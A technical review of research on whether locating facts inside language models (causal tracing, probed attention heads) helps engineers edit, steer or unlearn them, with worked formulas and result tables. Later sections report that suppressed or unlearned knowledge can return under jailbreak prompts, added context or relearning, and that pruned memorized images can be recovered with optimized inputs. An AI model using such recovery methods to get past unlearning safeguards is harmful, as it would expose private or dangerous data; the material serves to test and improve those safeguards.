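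2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the model's initial representation of "Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back the saved activation at one token and one layer.

The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer, and scores each one by how much of the answer it brings back:

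tracing effect = P("Seattle") in the restored run − P("Seattle") in the corrupted run

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one activation raised it to 46.2%, the tracing effect would be 46.1 percentage points, half the drop the noise caused.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the name's last token recovered 8.7 of them. Most of the effect at that token came from MLP layers, since restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a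 subject once the model has processed its name.

### Rewriting the fact with ROME

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), relies on the idea that an MLP layer works like a memory. The layer's neurons produce a list of numbers k, the key, which identifies the subject. A weight matrix W then turns the key into the layer's output Wk, the value, which carries facts about that subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

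1. Find the key k* by averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over several short texts that end with the name.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that the key k* produces v*, while disturbing other memories as little as possible:

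new W = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C is a matrix that records how keys vary in ordinary text. The new W maps k* exactly to v*. An edit can also spread to similar subjects, because any other key k receives a share of the same change, equal to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*). For example, if C is the identity matrix and k* = (1, 0), the key (0.2, 0.98) receives a fifth of the change.

None of these steps requires the layer to have supplied "Seattle" originally. The second step searches for any output of the chosen layer that makes the model produce "Paris", and an engineer can run it at any layer.

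Meng and colleagues tried edits at different combinations of layer and token. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over best to reworded prompts at layer 18, close to the layer with the largest tracing effect. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But they conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one of these layers is weak evidence of where the fact was stored before the edit.

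### Tracing results against edit success

Meng and colleagues had found that, on average, facts trace to the middle layers and edits there work well. Both can be true even if tracing a particular fact does not help an engineer decide where to edit it. Hase and colleagues tested whether it helps, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. Many of the facts had their largest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its multi-layer successor MEMIT edit.

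They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success with a rewrite score, where P is the probability of the new answer:

rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before) / (1 − P before)

If the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the rewrite score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Across facts, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

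The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variance presumably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. This also left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing hardly did better on reworded prompts, where edits succeeded less uniformly. There the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, for a version of the test that zeroed activations instead of restoring them, and even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

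Tracing may fail to help because inserting a false fact is a different task from recalling a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the editing problem, using ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The table shows the variants applied to the Space Needle and the results over all the facts, with ranges covering the four editing methods.

| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by the layer | Most that tracing added |
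|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Paris" | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer from the corrupted run | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Seattle" less likely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Seattle" more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Seattle" despite the noise | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which has the same noisy input and target as tracing but little practical use. Even there, an engineer would get better results by always editing an early-to-middle layer than by following the trace. Erasure matters more for safety, but tracing added at most 0.3 points there, even though one would expect knowing where a fact is to help.

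These models are old and small, and newer work has not fully repeated the test fact by fact. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared tracing with editing in Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In the two masked models, edits succeeded over a broad range of layers. The best range overlapped with the traced range but did not match it, so Park and Jo chose their layers by measuring edit success directly. Others still rely on tracing. For example, the editing method in *Moir* (2026) targets the six consecutive layers with the largest total tracing effect.

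A trace can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced "Paris" to layer 12, 16 or 20 of GPT-2 XL, depending on which of three sentences about the Eiffel Tower they used. These are a few examples from a software demonstration, so they do not show how common the problem is. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more systematic difference for rules. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule traced to earlier layers, while worked instances traced to middle layers. An engineer who traces only one form of a rule could miss layers that matter for the others.

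### Probed heads, random heads and the best edit

Engineers can also change a model's behaviour by steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Wang and Veitch used steering to ask how much they could learn about a location in a model from a successful edit there. They worked with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

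They first repeated an existing method called inference-time intervention. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from the head's activations whether an answer is true. They selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and steered each one with

new head output = old head output + α · σ · u

The direction u points from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. The number σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. The score was the product of the answers' truthfulness and informativeness, since a model that declines to answer avoids falsehoods without being useful.

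Wang and Veitch compared steering the probed heads with steering 16 random heads, and repeated the comparison with 16 random sets. Steering the probed heads gave clearly higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Most researchers would accept this as good evidence that the selected heads are special.

But the simple edit gets its direction from the same activations that the probe uses. If a head's activations barely distinguish true answers from false ones, its probe will be inaccurate and its steering direction will be mostly noise. So the random heads might have failed because the recipe produced a poor edit for them, even though a good one was available.

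To find the best edit at each location, Wang and Veitch trained it. They used a fine-tuning objective that raises the probability of true answers relative to false ones, and limited the change in each attention layer to

change in layer output = (a · o) · Wb

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, W is the layer's output matrix, and training adjusts the vectors a and b. The vector b determines which heads the edit writes through, so setting its entries for all other heads to zero confines the edit to the chosen heads. Without this restriction, the trained edit did far better than inference-time intervention, and Wang and Veitch treated its score as the best achievable. Trained edits at the 16 probed heads almost matched that score. Trained edits at the same random heads that had failed before also almost matched it in many cases.

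They then trained edits at 24 randomly chosen single heads, one at a time. Edits at five of the heads matched the unrestricted edit, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the 24 are a fair sample, between about 70 and 430 of the model's heads would each be sufficient. This also helps explain the result for larger sets. If a fifth of all heads are each sufficient, a random set of 16 has about a 97% chance of containing at least one.

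What we learn from comparing edits at the located heads with edits at random places depends on how strong the edit is. A weak edit tests how well one editing method suits each place, and it can favour the located heads because the same statistics were used to choose both the heads and the edit. Using the best edit for each place instead tests how much control that place allows. If editing random places then works equally well, success at the located heads is not evidence for the localization.

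This result is not evidence against localization either, because a trained edit brings in new information from thousands of examples, and the rest of the model may respond to that information wherever it enters the residual stream. The single-head test also has a gap. Wang and Veitch restricted b but not a, so an edit that wrote through one head could still adjust its strength according to the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and might have used information about truthfulness that other heads had computed. They also found that the probed heads kept a slight advantage when the model chose among fixed answers, which they think may reflect what the model "knows" rather than what it generates.

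*LocUS* (2026) suggests why probe accuracy is a poor guide to steering. A probe, which is a simple classifier, could detect the property in many heads, but only a few heads wrote strongly in the corresponding direction. Selecting heads by how strongly they wrote usually worked better than steering whole layers. Locating a property can therefore help with simple edits, provided that the score used to locate it measures something the edit depends on.

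### Located and random places in newer models

Several teams have since compared located and random places in newer models, with mixed results. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Steering one to 12 causally located heads improved the answers, whereas steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains. But the experiment used the same steering method on both kinds of head and did not search for the best edit at the random ones, so Wang and Veitch's objection applies.

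Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, found the opposite. They selected heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in different ways, which gave 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. To steer the model, they forced the heads in a set to attend to one image in a grid of four. The steering score was the probability of the right answer when the heads attended to the right image, minus its probability when they attended to a wrong one. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, and none did significantly better than random sets from the same layers. Individual random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84.

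By contrast, blocking access to the image for two of the selected sets of heads lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points, while doing the same to 250 random sets per selected set had almost no effect on average. The model apparently depends on these heads, even though steering them gives no special control over its answers. Kadir and Sonntag used a very strong steering setting taken from earlier work. A pilot with weaker steering suggested that some selected sets may stand out from random ones. This would fit the pattern in Alpaca-7B, where the located heads had an advantage only under the weaker edit.

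In the largest recent test, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters that sometimes write a wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. For each error, they found the layer where the written sign's lead over the other sign was largest. Depending on the model and task, this layer was in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of errors. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the layers that contributed most to the sign. On new cases, this corrected or reversed between 4% and 93% of wrongly written minus signs, although the highest figure is based on only 14 signs, of which 13 changed. Random directions of the same size flipped one of 923 signs.

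Phi-4 had the most consistently late decisions (97% and 100% on the two tasks) but the fewest flips (about 4% on both). Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this in a plan they fixed before scoring the new cases. They attribute it to redundancy, since about 15 layers contribute to the sign, and to the model's large lead, which had a median of 17.8 logits on one task. Ablating the 15 layers with the most credit reduced the lead by only 1.34 logits, so the contributing layers they list don't explain most of it.

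The study's measure of localization is also very coarse. A model's next token has to be settled by the final layer, so a late peak is not surprising, and a signal written jointly by 15 layers is hardly well localized in the ordinary sense. The study shows that knowing roughly when a model's decision forms does not tell an engineer how easily they can change it, but it is weaker evidence about precise locations.

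Other results show that the choice of layer can matter a good deal for simple steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores each layer by how well a simple readout recovers the answer from its activations. The score correlated with steering success in all 12 combinations of model and question type, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.93. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while steering at layer 13 had no effect.

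The readout score stayed at zero through the first 70% to 80% of each model's layers. But *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that the best layers for steering behaviours such as sycophancy lay between 35% and 52% of the way through Llama and Mistral models. A score that works for place names may therefore miss the right layers for a broader behaviour. The benefit of restricting an edit to the located layers also depends on the steering method, as *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) found in audio-generating models.

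### When the old answer returns

All of these tests measure whether an edit works when the researcher checks it, but an edit that works on the test prompt can fail on another. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but returns to the old one after certain added text. In their example, an engineer changes the model's answer to "The President of the United States is" from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edit seems to succeed, but the old answer comes back if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

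Xie and colleagues tested seven editing methods with three kinds of added text: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing it. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a recent method, AlphaEdit, produced the new answer on every prompt used to make an edit and on 84% to 92% of the prompts that tested whether the edit generalized. The old answer returned in 73% of cases with the summary, 68% with the repeated answer and 35% with the question. For ROME, the figures were 55%, 62% and 38%. They built the dataset from cases in which a model edited with ROME had already given the old answer, so these figures are not failure rates for edits in general.

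To find the cause, the researchers copied activations from runs with the added text into runs without it. In the earlier layers, the added text weakened the new answer at the last token of the subject, but not enough for the old answer to overtake it. The old answer took the lead in later layers, at the end of the prompt, where certain attention heads brought it in. When the researchers zeroed those heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after a ROME edit, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57% to 36%, and the probability of the new answer rose from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely, as it was in the two Qwen models they tested, so these heads are only part of the cause.

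The evidence points to a second route to the old answer that bypasses the edited layer, but it is less clear that this route retrieves the stored fact. Every kind of added text either names the old answer or describes it, and some attention heads copy names from the prompt, as in the circuit for indirect object identification. The later heads might be copying "Joe Biden" from the question instead of retrieving the stored fact about who is president. Xie and colleagues argue that the heads contain the original knowledge, because parts of their output matrices yield the old answer when decoded. But they decoded those parts using the heads' activations on prompts with the added text, so a copying head could produce the same result.

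A prompt that names a third person would help distinguish the explanations. If the edited model answers with the third person, it is copying from the prompt. If it returns to Biden, it must still have another way to retrieve the old fact. The edit has failed in practice in both cases, but only the second would mean that the old fact is still in the weights.

### Storage and control

Hase and colleagues defend tracing by arguing that it shows which activations carry a fact, while editing shows where an engineer can best change the answer. The two methods measure different things, so a mismatch between their results does not show that the localization was wrong.

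Suppose that layers 5 and 8 of a model each add 2 logits to the lead of "Seattle" over "Paris", and that no other layer affects this lead. The fact is then stored in layers 5 and 8, and "Seattle" leads by 4. If an engineer edits layer 17 so that it adds 6 logits to "Paris", the model outputs "Paris" by a margin of 2, although layer 17 never stored the fact and layers 5 and 8 are unchanged. Hase and colleagues propose that an edit to one layer of GPT-J can similarly override information that has accumulated over five or ten others.

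In an example that fits this account, Benz and colleagues used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, the first sign of South Africa among the model's ten leading candidates appeared at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the leading candidate at layer 24. The model reached the new answer much earlier than the old one, which suggests the edit did not simply replace one stored birthplace with another.

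It is less clear why so many layers can override a fact. Meng and colleagues based their conjecture about interchangeable layers on a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues, which they cite as showing that reordering a transformer's layers makes little difference. Hase and colleagues cite the same paper for nearly the opposite point, that arbitrary swaps do great damage, so they find it surprising that edits succeed at so many layers.

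The defence succeeds in showing that a failed edit at the traced layer is no evidence against the localization, but it also implies that a successful edit there is no evidence for it. Hase and colleagues accept this implication, which rules out what many papers offer as their main confirmation. Tracing must therefore be tested another way, most directly by checking whether it can find knowledge that the experimenter has confined to known weights.

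An engineer who only wants the model to say "Paris" can edit any place that works reliably, but an override is not enough for someone who wants to remove a fact, because the original answer can return. In the calculation above, a prompt that makes layers 5 and 8 contribute 7 logits instead of 4 brings "Seattle" back by a margin of 1. Hase and colleagues' fact-erasure experiment does not settle whether tracing helps with removal, because they counted an erasure as successful if the answer became less likely on their test prompts, which an override can also achieve.

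### Comparisons to make before crediting a location

An engineer whose edit works at a located place should first try the same kind of edit at many random places of the same size and in the same layers. Kadir and Sonntag point out that earlier studies of visual heads had used a single random set, which could have scored almost anything. They rank the located set among R random ones and calculate

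p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

where b is the number of random sets that score at least as high. With one random set, p can't be lower than 0.5, however good the located set is. With 20 it can reach 0.048, and with 250 it can reach 0.004.

The engineer should then train the best edit at each place, using the same data and limit on edit size. If the located place is better only under the simple edit, its advantage may come from how the engineer constructed that edit, though it may still be a convenient place to steer. If it remains better under the best edit, it offers control that the random places do not. It still may not be unique, because the sample could have missed an equally good place. This could easily happen, since Yavuz found disjoint groups of neurons that could each flip the same answer.

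Success on the target prompt is not enough to compare two edits. The table shows Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL. The first column gives the share of facts for which the new answer was more likely than the old one. The second gives the same share for reworded prompts, and the third the share of related subjects for which the old answer correctly remained more likely.

| Method | New answer on the target prompt | New answer on reworded prompts | Related subjects still correct |
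|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

The three methods score almost the same in the first column. The second column shows that limited fine-tuning often changed the answer only for the original wording, and the third shows that unlimited fine-tuning damaged what the model said about other subjects. All three methods changed a single layer, so such differences can come from the method as well as the place, which is another reason to use the same method at every place. The reworded prompts should include some that mention the old answer, because ordinary paraphrases would not have exposed the failures that Xie and colleagues found.

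Side effects can also show that an edit acts on something broader than its target. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a direction in Llama-3.3-70B to correct wrong minus signs in determinants. This also flipped 131 of 138 correct minus signs, but none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction controlled whether the model wrote a minus sign, regardless of whether a minus was correct. If they had tested it only on errors, they could easily have concluded that they had found the source of the mistakes.

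## Unlearning at the located weights

Private or dangerous knowledge has to stay gone, so overriding the old answer is not enough. Unlearning is the attempt to remove such knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. Engineers who update only the weights where the knowledge was located hope to remove it more thoroughly and with less damage to everything else. This approach assumes that particular weights have to change. Researchers have tested that assumption by training models to store the knowledge in a location chosen in advance.

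### Forgetting and retaining

The forget set contains the examples the model should no longer be able to reproduce, and the retain set contains examples on which it should behave as before. In TOFU, a widely used benchmark, the model learns 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and a common forget set is 10% of them. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines the goal as a model indistinguishable from one retrained on the retain set alone. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) add that forgetting should extend to paraphrases and that the procedure should take less compute than retraining.

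The two aims conflict. A simple objective called gradient difference adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = error on the retain set − λ · error on the forget set

Raising λ makes the model forget more but usually also damages what it should keep, so single results are hard to compare. A method that removes 90% of the forget set and keeps 80% of the retain set is not clearly better or worse than one that removes 70% and keeps 95%.

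Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, therefore compare whole curves. They blend the original and unlearned models in 5% steps to get a series of models that have forgotten progressively more. For each model they calculate extraction strength, the share of an answer that it can complete without help. A model that needs the first two words of a ten-word answer to produce the rest has an extraction strength of 0.8. Forget strength is 1 minus the average extraction strength on the forget set, and retain strength is the average on the retain set. The area under the curve of one against the other summarises the trade-off. A method that loses a point of retention for every point of forgetting scores 0.5, and one that forgets without losing any retention scores 1.

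They also report how well the model has forgotten when its general usefulness has dropped to 95% of the original. They measure this with TOFU's forgetting score, which is negative here and better the closer it is to zero. Both measures are based entirely on the model's outputs.

### How removal can look complete

Like an override, unlearning can stop a model from producing an answer while its weights still hold the knowledge. The output of an MLP layer is a sum of value vectors, one for each neuron, and each vector is multiplied by its neuron's activation m:

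layer output = m₁·v₁ + m₂·v₂ + m₃·v₃ + …

Suppose v₁ stores a fact and adds 1 unit of support for the answer per unit of activation, while v₂ is unrelated to the fact. An engineer can erase the fact from v₁, or can leave v₁ alone and change v₂ so that it contributes −2 units of support per unit of activation.

| Edit | Support on the test question (m₁ = 2, m₂ = 1) | Support on a reworded question (m₁ = 2, m₂ = 0.5) |
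|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Erase the fact from v₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Change v₂ to cancel it | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Both edits pass the test, but the second works only where the two neurons are active in the right proportion. Even the first edit can fail if a third neuron holds a copy of the fact and is active only on, say, multiple-choice questions. The backup heads for indirect object identification took over on the same prompts the researchers were testing, so the failure was easy to see. A second route that is inactive on the test prompts is more dangerous because the test results don't reveal it.

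In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for knowledge left in the weights. They searched two 7-billion-parameter models for value vectors that promote the vocabulary of a single concept. One vector in Llama 2, for example, raises the scores of "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry" and "wand". They kept a vector only if adding noise to it damaged the model's answers about its concept but not about others. The 285 vectors they kept make up the ConceptVectors benchmark. They then unlearned each concept with standard methods and with an oracle called Needle, which damages only the known vector.

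The table shows part of the results for Llama 2. The first column gives the overlap between the words that the vector promotes before and after unlearning. The other two give BLEU scores comparing the model's answers with its original ones, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Overlap of promoted words | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
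| MEMIT, adapted for removal | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Gradient difference changed the answers drastically and the vector hardly at all, as one would expect if it suppresses the knowledge. But Needle, which destroys the vector, left the answers much closer to the originals than the other methods did. Hong and colleagues call Needle an upper bound for their benchmark because they chose concepts that have a clear vector, but it can be an upper bound only for erasing the vector itself. The remaining answers must come from somewhere else, and they accept that other parameters probably encode the concept too.

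The better evidence for Needle comes from tests with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. On ten concepts in Llama 2, Needle kept the score for the unlearned concept below 0.05 under such prompts, while the score for other concepts stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. At that level of retention, the other methods scored over 0.4 higher on the concept they were meant to remove. In the other model, OLMo, the gap was only about 0.1. MEMIT changes about 44,000 value vectors instead of one, which Hong and colleagues suggest helps when several vectors hold the knowledge.

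They also found that most of the jailbreaks increased the activation of the concept vectors, and concluded that the attacks restore suppressed knowledge. Their measurements support this only weakly, because one attack seems to activate these vectors whether or not unlearning has suppressed them. It raised the average activation from 1.42 to 2.16 in a model after unlearning, but also from 2.50 to 3.58 in the original model.

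A second route can lie in a part of the model that the method never considers. Most methods for erasing a concept change the MLP layers, but the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model, also carry some knowledge of what the token refers to. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) removed concept-related components from the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept. They tested 18 concepts with four-option questions, on which guessing gives 25%. After a relearning test, Llama-3.1-8B recovered to 70–76% accuracy with earlier methods, but only to 35% when they edited both the MLP layers and the embeddings.

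The knowledge left in the embeddings therefore made relearning easier, although the comparison does not show how many other places matter. As a control, Suslik and colleagues replaced the same embeddings with an average or added noise to them, and both alternatives removed less. This shows that their edit is better than a crude one at the same tokens, but it provides less evidence about whether those tokens are the right place to edit.

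The clearest evidence that a location can depend on the input comes from image generators. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf et al., 2026) studied Stable Diffusion v1.4, which reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when given their captions. Two existing methods find the weights responsible and delete them. The researchers searched for numerical inputs that could replace the caption and make the pruned model produce the same image. They counted an image as memorized if at least one of ten attempts was a near-copy.

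| Model | With the original caption | With an optimized input |
|---|---|---|
| After pruning with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After pruning with Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Unpruned, images it had not memorized | 0% | 0% |

Before pruning, the captions reproduced 98% of the memorized images. A sufficiently long search for inputs can force the model to draw almost anything, so Kowalczuk and colleagues limited the search to 50 steps, after finding that an arbitrary image takes more than 500. Inputs that led to the same image produced different activations inside the model, and the two pruning methods selected inconsistent sets of weights for that image. Pruning the weights that one caption activates therefore breaks the link from that caption to the image but leaves the image in the model. Fine-tuning the whole model against many such inputs removed the images more reliably. These results all come from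 one old model, chosen because it is the only one with a large published list of memorized images.

### Choosing which weights to update

Methods for localized unlearning differ mainly in how they score weights. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes three methods. SalUn updates the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. WAGLE estimates how much each weight contributes to unlearning, and CLUE traces circuits to separate neurons specific to the forget set from those also used for other knowledge.

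A weight with a large gradient does not necessarily store the knowledge. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that the final layers have large gradients, yet unlearning worked poorly when it was limited to the last two layers. Adjusting weights near the output can easily change any answer, wherever the model retrieves it.

Lee and colleagues used each of three scoring methods to select 10% of the value vectors in two models, and also selected 10% at random for comparison. They then applied the same unlearning objective to each selection (NPO, which lowers the probability of the old answers relative to the original model).

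| Vectors chosen by | Llama-3.1-8B, trade-off | Llama-3.1-8B, forgetting at 95% utility | OLMo-2-7B, trade-off | OLMo-2-7B, forgetting at 95% utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random choice had the best average in every column, but some of the differences are tiny, such as the 0.004 between random choice and WAGLE in the second column, and the random results come from only three seeds. WAGLE originally scores individual weights, so selecting whole vectors may have disadvantaged it. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with WAGLE's own procedure, which updates the top 80% of weights. WAGLE's trade-off was again slightly worse than that of a random 80% (0.532 against 0.536). But this is a weak test,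 because a random 80% of the weights is expected to include 80% of whatever WAGLE selects.

Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2025), however, found that a new way of choosing weights did help. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, they selected weights using ideas from research on where networks memorize individual examples, then fine-tuned only those weights on the data to be retained. Across several datasets and forget sets, this gave better trade-offs than earlier ways of choosing weights. Some choices are evidently worse than others, but many could still be equally good. A new scoring method can also beat its predecessors without beating chance if they do worse than chance, as in the table above.

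### A known location that gave no advantage

Random choice might do well simply because the scoring methods fail to find the right weights. Lee and colleagues removed this uncertainty with an oracle location, meaning weights known to hold the knowledge because the experimenter confined its training to them. The experiment had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the retain set. This model had never seen the forget set, so it served as the ideal result.
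2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set, keeping all other weights fixed.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice, once by updating those same vectors and once by updating a different random 10%.

They did this with NPO and three other objectives. WGA raises the model's error on the forget set, DPO trains it to prefer "I don't know", and RMU pushes its internal activations in a random direction. The table gives the area under the trade-off curve, averaged over five seeds.

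| Objective | Llama-3.1-8B, random | Llama-3.1-8B, oracle | OLMo-2-7B, random | OLMo-2-7B, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Across both measures, the oracle did better than the random vectors in nine of 16 comparisons and worse in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3. Judging by the spread between seeds, the oracle could still have an advantage of 0.01 or 0.02 in the area for most objectives, but one much above 0.03 is unlikely. Switching from DPO to NPO on Llama raised the area by 0.13, so the objective mattered far more than the location. A smaller test on synthetic personal records also found no significant difference between the random vectors (0.473) and the oracle (0.482, p = 0.44).

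Lee and colleagues also considered whether the objectives were too indirect to benefit from a good location, since they all specify what the model should output but not how the weights should produce it. They therefore trained the vectors to reproduce the ideal model's MLP outputs layer by layer. The random vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as the oracle vectors.

The small example with v₁ and v₂ suggests how this can happen. When the engineer updates only the random vectors, the vectors that learned the forget set do not change, so they still contain everything that training put there. The updated vectors must be cancelling or overriding it further on, and they can do so accurately enough to match the ideal model's outputs on the test data. Lee and colleagues conclude that unlearning does not require a particular set of weights, which is fair as a conclusion about changing the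 model's behaviour. They did not run a recovery test, however, so the experiment leaves open whether knowledge removed at the random vectors is easier to bring back.

### A known location that resisted recovery

Boglioni and colleagues tested recovery in models built for the purpose. They took 1,200 synthetic people with email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, picked individually from across most of the model. They continued pretraining 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on a mix of personal data and ordinary text. Each person's data could update only their group's weights, while ordinary text updated all the weights. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models memorized too little to be useful.

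Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the experimenters knew which 15% of the eligible weights held the knowledge to be removed. They could therefore measure localization precision, the probability that a random weight from that 15% scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere on some measure of how unlearning changed it. A score of 0.5 means the method picks out those weights no better than chance. The experimenters tried several measures of change and credited each method with its best score.

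They tested AlphaEdit, which edits the MLP layers where earlier researchers had located facts; MemFlex, which selects modules by their gradients; and SimNPO, which updates the model without localizing anything. Their oracle, OracleGrad, applies gradient difference but updates only the weights known to hold the forget set. The table shows the results for email addresses. The answer columns give the percentage of tokens that matched the correct answer, and MMLU broadly tests general knowledge.

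| Method | Localization precision, 1B | Forget answers, 1B | Retain answers, 1B | Forget answers, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | 37.1% | +0.2 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | 1.6% | −1.5 points |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | 9.8% | −28.8 points |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | 1.6% | −1.5 points |

The oracle's precision is high by construction, since it could change only the target weights. The other methods scored low, but the target weights were scattered at random, so every module contains about the same share of them, and choosing whole modules or layers cannot find them better than chance. Boglioni and colleagues also checked AlphaEdit and MemFlex within the modules those methods edited and found no improvement. The scores show that these methods failed to find the target weights, but not that they would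 fail on knowledge that ordinary training had concentrated in a few layers.

The recovery test measured how many of the 100 forgotten profiles each model revealed after further training on other people's data. AlphaEdit and MemFlex left many of the email addresses recoverable, SimNPO left fewer, and the oracle left the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise unlearning erases knowledge, while imprecise unlearning only hides it.

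Their other results complicate this conclusion. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did, although its precision was only 0.512 to 0.516. On licence numbers, the same profiles leaked under both methods, which suggests that some records are hard to remove by any method. With MemFlex, whose precision was 0.500, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked no phone numbers. Boglioni and colleagues call that an isolated exception, and it may be one. They also describe email addresses as more predictable than the other data. A model can partly guess an address from a name, so some apparent recoveries may be guesses. Testing a model that was never trained on these people's data would show how many to expect.

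### Why the two experiments differ

At first sight the experiments contradict each other, but they asked different questions of differently built models.

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the forget set went | 10% of the value vectors in MLP layers | 15% of individual weights in attention and MLP layers |
| How it got there | Fine-tuning with all other weights fixed | Continued pretraining, while ordinary text updated every weight |
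| Where the retain set went | All weights | A separate 15% of weights |
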